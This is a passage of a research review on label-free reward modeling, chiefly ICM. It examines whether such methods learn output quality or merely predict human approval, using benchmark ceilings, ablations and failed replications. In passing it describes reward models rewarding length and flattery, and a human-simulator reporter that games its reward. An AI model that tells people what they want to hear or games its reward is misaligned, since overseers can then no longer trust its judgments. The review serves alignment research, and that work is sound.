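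### Does mutual predictability answer the objection?

Wen and colleagues accept that CCS often fails because many prominent features satisfy its rules, and they present mutual predictability as the remedy. In their comparison, ICM was more accurate than CCS on school math problems (77.0% against 67.0%), TruthfulQA (90.9% against 63.0%) and Alpaca (68.0% against 53.0%), even though they used the best layer and direction for CCS.

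Their reply works against the theorems, since arbitrary labels no longer score as well as meaningful ones, but it is much weaker against the experiments. A preference version of the banana test would add "banana" to one randomly chosen response in each pair. The rule "the response with 'banana' wins" never contradicts itself, and a base model would presumably learn to predict it almost perfectly after a few dozen examples. If the word were instead at the end of the whole prompt, opposite claims would share it, and labels based on it would contradict each other. Alice's opinion would be just as easy to predict if she named the response she preferred, because the model could read the label from the prompt.

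Wen and colleagues also state that ICM cannot elicit a concept unless it is salient to the pretrained model. Salience is how readily a model picks up a feature or concept when asked to sort examples. Whether quality is more salient than approval is disputed. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ICM-like methods with competing features, and lists human beliefs among the features that may be more salient than truth. The gain over CCS on Alpaca does not show whether quality or approval is more salient, because the correct label there is the majority of four human votes.

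The ICM team has had doubts too. In a later note on Wen and colleagues' announcement, the writer reported that follow-up work had made them more skeptical that mutual predictability is "load-bearing". A reply in the discussion below gives an example of the cases that matter most, in which an AI system knows very well what people want to hear and this differs from what it believes to be true.

### Is quality simpler than rater error?

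A better reply is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If a base model represents answer quality as a single compact concept, and rater mistakes are unrelated to one another, then quality labels will be easier to predict from one another than approval labels.

Qiu and colleagues provide a formal counterpart. They treat the joint probability of a set of labels as a measure of how briefly one could write the labels down, given the base model. They then prove a bound on how far a labeling's accuracy on a small checked sample can be from its accuracy overall. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

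$$|\text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy on the sample}| \le \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\chi$ is the base-2 logarithm of the labels' joint probability and $N$ is the number of checked examples. The more compressible the labels, the smaller $-2\chi$ and the tighter the bound. This helps quality only if "accuracy" means agreement with the right answers. The proof works for any reference labels, so raters' votes would do equally well. With no checked examples, $N$ is 0 and the bound is infinite. For fully unsupervised methods, Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture about when the same benefit appears. ICM also uses mutual predictability in place of the joint probability, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

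Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training itself favors right answers over wrong ones. He trained small language models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to it and to every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solutions' share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% after matching for length, so training did not filter out the false rule. With one differently built false rule, however, the correct solutions' share was 55.6%, and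 Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

In a further experiment, a digit visible in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. At 474 million parameters, the correct share fell to 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when errors were unpredictable. The correct answer still received 65.1% of the combined probability of itself and the wrong answer in the training data, so the low overall share could reflect less confidence in the right answer rather than a shift toward the false rule. The experiments used small models and arithmetic errors, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Still, his results suggest that simplicity protects against unpredictable errors much better than against regular ones.

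Raters make both kinds of error. If they guess on the 10 pairs in the disagreement set, the approval labels for those pairs are nearly random. At a probability of 0.5 each, they add −6.93 to the total, compared with −5.11 for the quality labels, and the quality labels score about 91 points higher overall at $\alpha = 50$. But the biases toward length and flattery in preference data suggest that raters who can't tell which answer is right often rely on visible features, which follow a pattern that a model can read from the text.

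Predicting approval need not take a longer description than judging quality, because a model can predict what people will approve of without working out what is right. On the coat question, it can predict the vote from the compliment and the fluent explanation without multiplying anything. *ELK prize results*, from Christiano and colleagues' group, the Alignment Research Center, raises the same possibility for reporters. It discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to the predictor's internal state. In the counterexample, the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, and it games the reward by using that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. This shows a possible failure, but it doesn't establish that a human simulator is simpler in a trained language model.

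### Expert judgment in the training text

Pretraining data also contains judgments by people with more expertise than the typical rater, such as teachers' corrections, code reviews and errata. A base model that can predict what a math teacher would write in the margin of the coat answer has access to something much closer to quality than the votes of hurried raters.

This makes it more likely that a base model represents quality. But ICM may still pick a different labeling, since the model can also imitate laypeople. Much then depends on the prompt. When Farquhar and colleagues tried several prompts for Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, the default prompt gave poor accuracy. Accuracy improved when the prompt introduced a professor instructed to take questions literally and avoid common myths, and also when it gave those instructions without the professor. The effect was less systematic in other models.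 ICM's phrase "more helpful and harmless" comes from research on training assistants with human raters, so it may elicit a rater's judgment more readily than an expert's.

How often each view appears in the training text probably matters too. When Krestnikov made a consistent false rule more common than the correct method, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs at a ratio of 60 to 40, and in 90% at 80 to 20. Experts write a larger share of the text on some subjects than on others, so they should influence a base model more on those subjects. Tasks that experts misjudge form another disagreement set, with experts in place of the typical rater.

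### What quality needs in order to win

With no contradictions on either side, the gap between the two scores is

$$U(\text{quality}) - U(\text{approval}) = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{q_i}{a_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability the base model gives to label $i$ when all the labels follow quality, and $a_i$ the probability when they all follow approval. Quality has the higher score exactly when this sum is positive, and several things have to hold for that to be likely.

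The base model must be able to judge quality on the disagreement set, and it must actually do so while reading the pair. Burns and colleagues name both as requirements for CCS. The second is hard to meet in ICM, which takes the model's next word as its verdict, so the model cannot work through the problem in writing first. Checking a thousand lines of code in a single step is much harder than noticing that the code has tidy comments.

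Raters' mistakes must also follow no pattern that the model can learn from the text. This is plausible for short sums, where people make careless mistakes. It is much less plausible for a long proof with a hidden gap, where the polish that persuades raters is visible in the text. Quality must also score higher than every other simple ranking, including length, and the search must reach the quality labels from its random start.

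A few trusted labels could replace most of these assumptions, although the method would no longer be label-free. Only labels from the disagreement set would help choose between quality and approval. If that set is 10% of the data, checking 29 random pairs gives a 95% chance of including at least one pair from it. If it is 1%, the same chance takes 299 checks. The checker also has to be right about the pairs that ordinary raters get wrong.

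## Agreement with human votes on preference benchmarks

A common way to test a label-free reward model is to count how often it picks the response that human raters picked. The count shows whether a method beats guessing and how it compares with training on human labels. It is much less useful for telling whether the model learned output quality or predicted human approval, because the label a benchmark treats as correct is often itself a human vote.

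### The Alpaca result

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 2,048 Alpaca training pairs with the base model Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned the model on those labels, and tested it on 933 other pairs. The gold label for each test pair was the majority vote of four raters. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the training set's human labels, which record one rater's choice per pair. They also tried labels from GPT-4o, which had learned from human feedback, using the most common of its ten answers for each pair.

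| Source of the labels | Agreement with the four-rater vote |
|---|---|
| ICM | 68.0% |
| One human rater per pair | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search, a probe fitted without labels | 53.0% |

ICM's lead over human labels is 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test pairs. Wen and colleagues' error margins of 0.6 and 0.7 points describe the spread over three runs and leave out chance variation in which pairs were in the test. If the two models chose differently on a quarter of the pairs, that variation alone would give the gap a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it is safer to conclude that ICM did about as well as single human raters.

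Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did no better than the human labels because the human data in its own training limits its judgment. Disagreement among the test's raters also limits every score in the table.

### What the raters were judging

Alpaca originally had one answer per request. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected human choices between pairs of answers, and the labels that Wen and colleagues used almost certainly come from there. The raters were 16 crowdworkers who had agreed with the researchers' own choices on more than 70% of the questions in a qualifying test. They earned 25 cents per pair, and the researchers expected each pair to take a minute at most. The instructions mention helpfulness, natural language and accuracy, then aesthetics, and finally ask for a choice "based on your judgment and based on your own preference", so the labels include personal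 taste by design.

Both answers in each pair came from the same small model, a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, and some pairs differed only in punctuation. Dubois and colleagues found that one rater's choices matched the majority of three others 66% of the time.

The raters also preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and answers containing lists 69%. Reinforcement learning on their votes raised the average answer length from 278 to 683 characters. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the trained model wrote a fluent history that credits "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was chancellor of Germany, not mayor of Berlin. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether the training had improved accuracy or knowledge.

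### How high a score can go

Suppose that most people would choose the same response in each pair, and that each of the four raters independently chooses it 70% of the time. All four choose it in 24.0% of cases (0.7⁴), and exactly three do in 41.2%. The vote is tied in another 26.5%, and a coin toss then picks the majority's choice half the time. The vote therefore matches the majority's choice in 24.0 + 41.2 + 13.2 = 78.4% of cases. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would agree with the vote about 78% of the time, while one more rater from the same population would agree with it only about 61% of the time.

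The 66% agreement in AlpacaFarm implies slightly more reliable raters. Under the same assumptions, each rater would agree with the verdict about 74% of the time, and the ceiling would be about 83%.

The 70% agreement rate may vary between pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If raters agreed with the verdict 90% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 70%, but the ceiling would fall to about 74%.

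This noise gives a simple explanation of how a method can beat human labels on a test made of human votes. The human-trained model learned from one rater per pair, so if raters side with the verdict 70% of the time, 30% of its training labels contradict the verdict. That is as much noise as randomizing 60% of perfect labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomized and 75.7% with half randomized. The loss on 2,048 Alpaca pairs may differ, but a gap of 2.5 points would not be surprising. A model that had learned the typical rater's taste from its pretraining text could beat one trained on single noisy votes without being any better at judging quality.

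A model that tracked quality perfectly would lose points wherever raters are fooled. If the population's verdict is the worse response on a fraction $d$ of the pairs, such a model's expected score is

$$0.784\,(1-d) + 0.216\,d$$

because on those pairs it matches the vote only when the vote happens to go against the verdict. With raters fooled on 10% of pairs, a perfect judge of quality scores 72.7%, nearly 6 points below a perfect predictor of approval. With raters fooled on 18%, it scores about 68%, the same as ICM.

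So ICM's score is equally consistent with a flawless judge of quality, on a test where raters are fooled on 18% of pairs, and with an imperfect predictor of approval that misjudges the population's verdict on 18% of pairs. Each disagreement with the verdict lowers the score by the same amount, whether the model or the crowd was wrong.

A rule that always picks the longer answer could do nearly as well. If the 62% preference for longer answers refers to individual votes, this rule would match a four-rater vote about 67% of the time, under the same assumptions. Wen and colleagues did not include a length rule among their baselines. Length satisfies ICM's consistency rule, and the Alpaca score alone cannot rule out that ICM's labels largely follow length.

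### Equally accurate labels with random errors

Wen and colleagues checked whether any labels as accurate as ICM's would work just as well, since a base model might tolerate wrong labels. They made a second set with the same accuracy but random errors, and put each set into the prompt of a Llama base model as worked examples. ICM's labels gave substantially better results on every benchmark, including Alpaca.

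Mahbub and colleagues repeated the control on other data, comparing ICM's labels with labels of matched accuracy (to within half a percentage point) whose errors were random, and averaging over five random versions. ICM's labels led by about eight points on two opinion surveys and by less on preference pairs. On one of the surveys, the labels with random errors were no more useful than no examples at all.

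This control shows that ICM's errors are not random. Wen and colleagues suspect that its labels fit the model's own understanding of what is correct. But the errors would have a regular pattern whether the labels followed quality where raters are fooled, or followed length or a typical rater's taste too strictly. A model should learn any of these patterns more easily than random errors. A more informative control would compare ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors all favor the longer response.

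Agreement with the label is also weak evidence that the model judged the pair soundly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write a critique of both responses before choosing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%. Correct answers to math problems almost never came with flawed reasoning, since it is hard to reach the right number by bad reasoning, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time. However, Wang and colleagues graded each critique by its similarity to human raters' comments, so "flawed" partly means that the model's reasons differed from the raters'.

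### Opinions that ICM was asked to predict

The experiments by Mahbub and colleagues are also direct evidence that ICM can elicit predictions of approval. Their gold labels were the most common answers that a country's residents or a party's supporters gave to survey questions. ICM labeled example questions without seeing any survey answers, and a chat model then used those examples to predict the group's opinion on other questions. For countries, the chat model was right 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real survey answers. For American political affiliations, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. On preference pairs judged by particular kinds of user, they were 78.7% and 79.2%.

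Predictions improved for Turkey and Jordan, barely changed for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. They improved for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose views are presumably harder to guess from their affiliation.

The prompt in these experiments specifies which group's opinion to predict, while the Alpaca prompt's criterion is "more helpful and harmless", with no group specified. ICM's success with named groups therefore doesn't prove that it predicts the typical rater's opinion on Alpaca. It does show that searching for coherent labels works at least as well when the target is explicitly an opinion, so high agreement with votes doesn't require special access to quality.

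### Moral judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether ICM could elicit moral judgments from four base models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-13B). One of their datasets was a sample of 2,024 judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. On this sample, ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time for all four models. Without ICM, the smaller Llama model did little better than chance, and the larger one reached about 75%.

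The other main dataset, ETHICS, sorts its scenarios by moral framework. Several English-speaking crowdworkers in the US, Canada and the UK labeled each item, and the dataset includes only items with a strong consensus, for example four out of five. The longer scenarios about everyday morality come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly, and are also limited to cases with strong agreement. The table shows the models' accuracy on two of the frameworks without examples and with ICM.

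| Model | Commonsense morality | Utilitarian comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

Larger models did better on the utilitarian comparisons, but the gain from ICM was still small. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 76% to 82%, compared with a rise from under 80% to 94% on scenarios about duties and fairness.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have considerable moral reasoning ability, which ICM activates. The results are also consistent with ICM eliciting good predictions of what most people would say. The labels come from crowds, and the Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of participants' views rather than a standard of right and wrong. The 96% was on items filtered to remove most disagreement, so a predictor of approval could score almost perfectly on them. ETHICS has also been public since 2020, so a model's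 pretraining data may include some of its items.

Whether a reward model learns output quality or predicted human approval matters less for everyday morality, because it is hard to say what would make it wrong to feed a neighbor's dog expired meat if nearly everyone thought it was fine. People who believe in moral facts independent of opinion will disagree. To tell the two apart, they would need cases where most people are mistaken, and the consensus filter does not identify them.

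The utilitarian comparisons are closer in form to the pairs that train a reward model. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for many people, but their own example involves little of either. The task is to choose the more pleasant of two scenarios. In one, someone plays hide and seek with a younger brother, who giggles and smiles whenever he is caught. In the other, the game tires him out enough to nap without whining. Pretraining text probably contains much less evidence about how people rank two pleasant experiences than about whether an act is wrong, which could explain the low scores under either reading. If so, ICM's results on commonsense morality are a poor guide to how well it would compare two acceptable chatbot answers.

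In another test, the correct answers came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead of a crowd. The test statements assign rights to 213 groups, such as "women have the right to equal pay". ICM made errors on 4.1% of the statements, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for chat versions. But the correct answer for a given right is the same for every group, and ICM labels each statement in the context of the others, so the improvement may come from making the labels uniform.

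Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a Mistral-based reward model, starting from ICM's labels for 4,000 Norm Bank examples. It agreed with the crowd on 71.3% to 75.4% of held-out judgments, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. An assistant trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with an assistant trained against the reward model that used human labels. The reward model's accuracy is still measured against the crowd's opinion.

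### Where benchmarks get their gold labels

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) describes another benchmark that uses votes, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its Human part has 16,038 response pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, each labeled by one user's vote. The best result in the paper on this part is 68.6%, from a panel of AI judges, and the best single reward model reached 66.6%. If individual users agreed with the majority 70% of the time, even a perfect predictor of the majority's preference would score only 70%.

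*Search Arena* (2025), a collection of votes on chatbots that search the web, does not treat the preferred response as the correct one. Experts who checked 100 of its votes agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. This is partly because the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, so the longer answer may often have also been the better one.

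The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses a looser measure of human approval, comparing Reddit comments by their upvotes, which also depend on when a comment appeared and how many people saw it.

In some benchmarks the gold labels come from AI models. According to *WorldPM* (2025), GPT-4 was the main annotator for the benchmark RMB, and people checked its work. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, builds its labels from scores by Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini. It acknowledges that testing AI judges on AI labels could be circular, but notes that people verified the labels and that only one of the 19 tested models helped produce them. This addresses the problem of a model being graded on its own work, but not the problem of tastes that many AI models share, which they may have picked up from similar human votes.

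Benchmarks based on correctness are most likely to separate quality from approval. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) chose this approach for *RewardBench 2* because they consider preferences between responses subjective. In one of its six parts, a program checks whether a response obeys an instruction such as answering without the letter u. The researchers verified every math item by hand. The factuality part is weaker evidence because it relies on two AI models agreeing that a response is accurate, with spot checks by people.

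RewardBench 2 also tests ties. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to "Name a color of the rainbow", and a reward model loses points if the gap between their scores is larger than the gap between right and wrong answers. Human votes on such a pair would reflect which color people like. The original RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues also used to score their Claude-based reward models, mixes hand-checked chat preferences with pairs of correct and buggy code. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes JudgeBench, another correctness benchmark, which has 620 pairs of responses from two AI models.

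PPE's Correctness part uses questions from five existing tests of knowledge, math, science, code and instruction following. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question from the same model, then marked each one right or wrong using answer keys and automatic checks. The wrong answers are real model mistakes, whereas the factual errors in RM-Bench's chat pairs were inserted deliberately. A rule based only on length picked the right answer over a wrong one 46% of the time on average, and 31% of the time on code. Such a rule would do quite well on Alpaca.

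Reward models rank differently on PPE's two parts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, report both scores for ten reward models. Four of them show the contrast:

| Reward model | Human part (rank) | Correctness part (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% (1st) | 62.0% (8th) |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 64.2% (tied 2nd) | 64.4% (2nd) |
| WildReward-8B | 62.5% (5th) | 65.6% (1st) |
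| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.2% (10th) | 64.1% (3rd) |

Across all ten models, the correlation between the ranking on votes and the ranking on correctness is about 0.03. With so few models, and scores only a few points apart, this can't establish that the two abilities are unrelated. But a high score on votes is little reason to expect a high score on correctness.

Frick and colleagues also trained nine versions of a Llama assistant, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy on the Human part predicted the assistants' ratings better than accuracy on the Correctness part, which they explain by saying that correctness and human preference do not necessarily align. When they adjusted the ratings for style, the Human part became a slightly worse predictor, while the Correctness part predicted them as well as before. This suggests that the Human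 part partly measures style.

Even PPE's Correctness part separates quality from approval only on pairs where human votes would disagree with the correctness labels. PPE has no votes on the Correctness pairs, so these pairs can't be identified from its data. Collecting votes would identify them, and a reward model trained on ICM's labels could then be scored on those pairs alone.

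## Ablations and replications: how little method the benchmark needs

On Alpaca, ICM's labels did about as well as the choices of single human raters. Much simpler procedures do as well, so the benchmark gives little reason to credit ICM's search. Wen and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, and concluded that mutual predictability was the most important term in ICM's score. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested that conclusion by dropping the search for mutually predictable labels and keeping the parts of ICM that need less compute, with the same datasets and base models.

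### Simple methods in place of the search

Their crudest method puts a few training examples into the prompt, marks half of them True and half False at random, and asks the base model about a new example, so the labels carry no information about which response is better. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy when prompted with gold labels, and well above its accuracy with no example. Four randomly labeled examples added about 10 points on GSM8K, where the task is to tell right solutions to school math problems from wrong ones, and about 13 points on TruthfulQA. A randomly labeled example still shows the model the form of the task, including that it ends with one of two words.

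Bootstrapping uses the model's own answers as examples in later prompts. The model labels some examples unaided, and eight of those answers, four True and four False, go into a prompt for labeling more. The new answers then supply the 128 examples in the prompt for the test questions. Using equal numbers of each label serves the same purpose as ICM's safeguard against calling everything True, and it suits these datasets because they are roughly balanced.

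Shrivastava and colleagues tried two refinements. The first reuses only the answers the model is most confident in, the top 64 of each kind out of 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after two. The second enforces consistency after every round by labeling the higher-scoring of two opposite claims "True" and the other "False", much as ICM's scalable variant does.

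They also used each method for fine-tuning. The model labels 512 examples, trains on them, labels the next 512 with its updated weights, and continues through three passes over the data.

For each method, they report how much of the gap it closes between the model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with gold labels. On GSM8K, prompting reached about 68% with gold labels, about 61% with random labels and roughly 51% with no examples, so random labels closed 10 of 17 points, or 59%. The ranges below are across datasets.

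| Method | Share of the prompting gap closed | Share of the fine-tuning gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Closing the whole gap is less impressive where gold labels add little. Alpaca's training labels are single raters' noisy choices, so a prompt full of them is easy to match. TruthfulQA's consistency rule uses the answer key, which gives an advantage to any method that enforces consistency.

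Fine-tuning on Alpaca and GSM8K needed even less of the method. Training on the model's own guesses, once they were made consistent, worked almost as well as training on gold labels. The guesses came from prompts with no examples, and there was no bootstrapping. This probably worked because comparing opposite claims cancels the base model's bias toward one word.

The ablation is evidence against the need for an explicit search, but it doesn't show that mutual predictability is useless. A model that labels new examples with its earlier labels in view tends to choose labels that the earlier ones predict, so bootstrapping raises mutual predictability without measuring it. Qiu and colleagues formalize this argument, showing that under certain settings simple bootstrapping approximately optimizes their joint measure of coherence and ICM optimizes a variant of it.

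Fabien Roger, an author of both studies, wrote the note under Wen and colleagues' announcement that raises doubts about mutual predictability. He had earlier tried the idea on probes, searching for consistent labels that a probe could predict on held-out examples. On standard true-or-false datasets, this did nearly as well as training a probe on correct answers. In the follow-up work, contrast-consistent search did about as well. Both methods favor a probe that separates the two groups of examples by a wide margin, so their similar results are unsurprising in hindsight.

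### Trouble reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran ICM itself, using the released code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On a dataset of blog posts, where the task is to guess which of two authors is a man, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems.

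Stopping at the peak would have rescued the Alpaca run, but finding the peak takes labels, which a label-free method does not have.

With so few examples, 46% is indistinguishable from chance. The search rarely accepts changes that lower its score by much, so it may have moved to labels that score well but are unrelated to the raters' votes. It may also have failed for some technical reason. Shrivastava and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the labels at each step, and plotting the score $U$ beside it would help distinguish these explanations. If $U$ rose while accuracy fell, the run would directly show that coherence can favor a labeling that raters reject.

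Without a stable run, they compared their baselines with ICM's published scores. Those scores come from the prompt with the stray space at the end, so ICM might do somewhat better than the comparison suggests.

Other attempts went better. One of Wen's coauthors reproduced the findings on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. With four base models, Alizadeh and colleagues got good agreement with crowd judgments of morality. Mahbub and colleagues, who share an author with the original paper, ran ICM with six models on four datasets. In most of the 24 model-dataset pairs, ICM recovered the bulk of the gain from gold labels, and in eight it outperformed them. The smallest model, OLMo-3-7B, predicted worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of the four datasets.

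Mahbub and colleagues repeated each search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring labels. This would discard a collapsed run if collapsed labels score lower. Neither they nor Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM with bootstrapping, so their results are good evidence that ICM can work, but they don't show that the search is needed.

The simple methods are also preferable because they take less computation. Bootstrapping labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256. Bootstrapping's computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, but ICM's grows with the square of that number. Labeling 30,000 examples with ICM would therefore take nearly 14,000 times as much computation as labeling 256, even if a prompt could hold them all.

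### Thirty thousand examples

Wen and colleagues trained on about 2,000 examples per dataset. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many gold-labeled examples, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000. Accuracy with gold labels rose by about 10 points. Most label-free methods did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes over the data. Nobody has tested the original ICM search with this many examples.

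The collapse probably comes from feedback, since errors in early rounds become training data for later ones. If the model still relabels 512 examples at a time, one pass over 30,000 examples has about 59 rounds of learning from its own labels, compared with four for 2,000. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a model trained on the majority vote of its own answers to math and logic problems. The collapse was much milder when the researchers used the true answers to discount examples where the vote was wrong, which suggests that wrong labels were the main cause.

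Shrivastava and colleagues could avoid the collapse by generating one fixed set of labels and training only on it. But when those labels came from random examples or bootstrapping, training on 30,000 examples worked no better than training on 2,000.

Wen and colleagues' Claude-based reward models kept improving with more data for longer. Going from 512 to 5,000 pairs raised the average RewardBench accuracy of the ICM-trained model from 63% to 69% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 74% to 79% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They used the scalable variant, which relabels each example with a model that did not train on it, and this may guard against some of the feedback. They expected further gains from more unlabeled data. The Alpaca and GSM8K results make that doubtful, though they come from simpler methods and smaller models. With Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, human labels gave a better reward model on average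 than ICM did.

### What the extra ten points could be

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger fine-tuning runs teach the model something new, while small runs only elicit what it has already learned. The larger runs could be teaching it aspects of real quality that the base model had not learned, or the habits of the people who labeled the data.

The gold labels on GSM8K depend on the final answer and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's check of the steps, so human taste is not a plausible explanation there. The model may have become better at checking arithmetic, or it may have learned surface signs of a wrong solution, since other language models wrote the solutions and their mistakes may share a style.

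Alpaca is harder to interpret, because its labels almost certainly come from Dubois and colleagues' crowdworkers, who tended to favor longer answers and lists. A model trained on 30,000 examples instead of 2,000 can learn these preferences in much finer detail, which would raise its score on a test made of votes from the same kind of rater.

The size of the gain is compatible with both readings. Adding ten points to the 65.5% that Wen and colleagues got from single votes would give about 75%, still below the estimated ceiling of 78–83% for a perfect predictor of the majority's choice. A perfect judge of quality would also score 75% if raters preferred the worse response on between 5% and 12% of pairs, which is plausible.

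Research on annotation gives some support to the idea of learned habits. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used three datasets of political texts that people had sorted into categories with written definitions. They shuffled the definitions among the category names, so that following the definitions gave a different label from the one the original annotators had chosen, and tested two small models before and after fine-tuning on the original annotations. Fine-tuning raised agreement with the annotators' choices by 5 to 29 points in all six combinations of model and dataset, but it reliably raised agreement with the supplied definitions in only one, by 2 points.

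Ordinary accuracy improved too, so a model can match human annotations better without following the written standard more closely. The parallel with Alpaca is loose because shuffled definitions create an artificial conflict, and training on the original annotations naturally strengthens the original link between texts and names. Mishra and colleagues also did not test whether the models had learned the annotators' mistakes.

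Wen and colleagues' results with Claude 4 Sonnet favor the view that reward models learn output quality. On two of RewardBench's harder test sets, Chat-hard and Math-debiased, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human-labeled pairs reached 66%. If answers in the math set are judged by correctness, as its name suggests, some of that gain is hard to explain by taste. However, the human labels were "production-grade" and probably better than a crowdworker's quick choice.

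The Alpaca data cannot show whether extra votes teach a model about quality or about the raters' habits, because they do not record which votes were mistakes. Experts could settle much of this by judging the pairs on which a model trained on 2,000 votes and one trained on 30,000 choose differently. If the experts mostly agreed with the model trained on 30,000, the extra votes taught it something about quality. If they agreed with it no more often than with the other model, the gain would come mostly from learning the raters' habits.

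### Where the concept comes from

A model cannot learn what "better" means from random labels. Since prompting with one random label matches prompting with gold labels on Alpaca, the model's standard for a better response must come from the wording of the task and from pretraining.

The wording may matter more than its length suggests. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B, the smaller of Mishra and colleagues' main test models, followed the original meaning of the category names on 56% of news reports about protests and the shuffled definitions on 11%. The model had already learned meanings for names such as "rally" and "march". It has presumably learned one for "helpful and harmless" too, so adding a careful definition of quality to the prompt might change the model's labels less than intended.

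Labels with a regular pattern, however, can change a model's predictions. When Mishra and colleagues swapped two category names on the examples in a prompt without changing the texts, the models' predictions moved toward the swapped names. ICM's search produces labels with a regular pattern, so it could move a model away from its initial idea of a better response, toward either quality or length.

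Alpaca is a poor test of whether a reward model has learned output quality or predicted human approval. Random, gold and bootstrapped labels all lead to similar accuracy on it, so labelings that differ only on a small disagreement set would be hard to tell apart by their scores. Canavan and colleagues, from the group behind the simple baselines, warn that testing only on standard preference datasets or GSM8K would probably make label-free methods look better than they are. They add that a failure could go unnoticed on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

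Mahbub and colleagues' experiments on opinion surveys show more clearly that a search can end up with coherent but inaccurate labels. For the three countries whose opinions ICM predicted worst, they found the question in each of four data splits whose label the model was least sure of. They set that label to the real survey answer and ran the search again. Accuracy on Nigerian opinions rose by about 33 points, to 70%. Setting the answer to a randomly chosen question instead gave only 42%. The coherence score fell after the correction, even though the labels were much more accurate.

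## Tests in which the wanted preference is not the obvious one

ICM's labels for Nigerian opinion were coherent but often wrong until someone supplied a few real answers. Several researchers have built tasks to provoke this kind of failure. Some tasks require a preference that a base model has no tendency to choose, and others add a second feature that is easier to pick up than the wanted one.

### Poems about the sun

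Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and always counted the poem that mentions the sun as the better one. They told the base model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The design almost guaranteed this result, because a person has to convey such a private preference through labels or a description. Adding "a poem is better if it mentions the sun" to the prompt would probably have been enough, though Wen and colleagues did not try it.

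A base model prompted with a hundred labels that follow the sun rule would probably pick up the pattern, so the rule may well have a high coherence score. ICM still didn't arrive at it in this experiment. Its search gives each pair the label that the model already rates as more likely, so a rule unrelated to how the model judges poems has little chance of spreading through the labels. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that regularity alone is not enough for a pattern to determine the labels.

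The experiment does not distinguish output quality from predicted approval, because labels would score about 50% whether they followed a poet's judgment, popular taste or length. Separating the two would require pairs of poems that critics and the public rank differently.

### Cues that compete with the right answer

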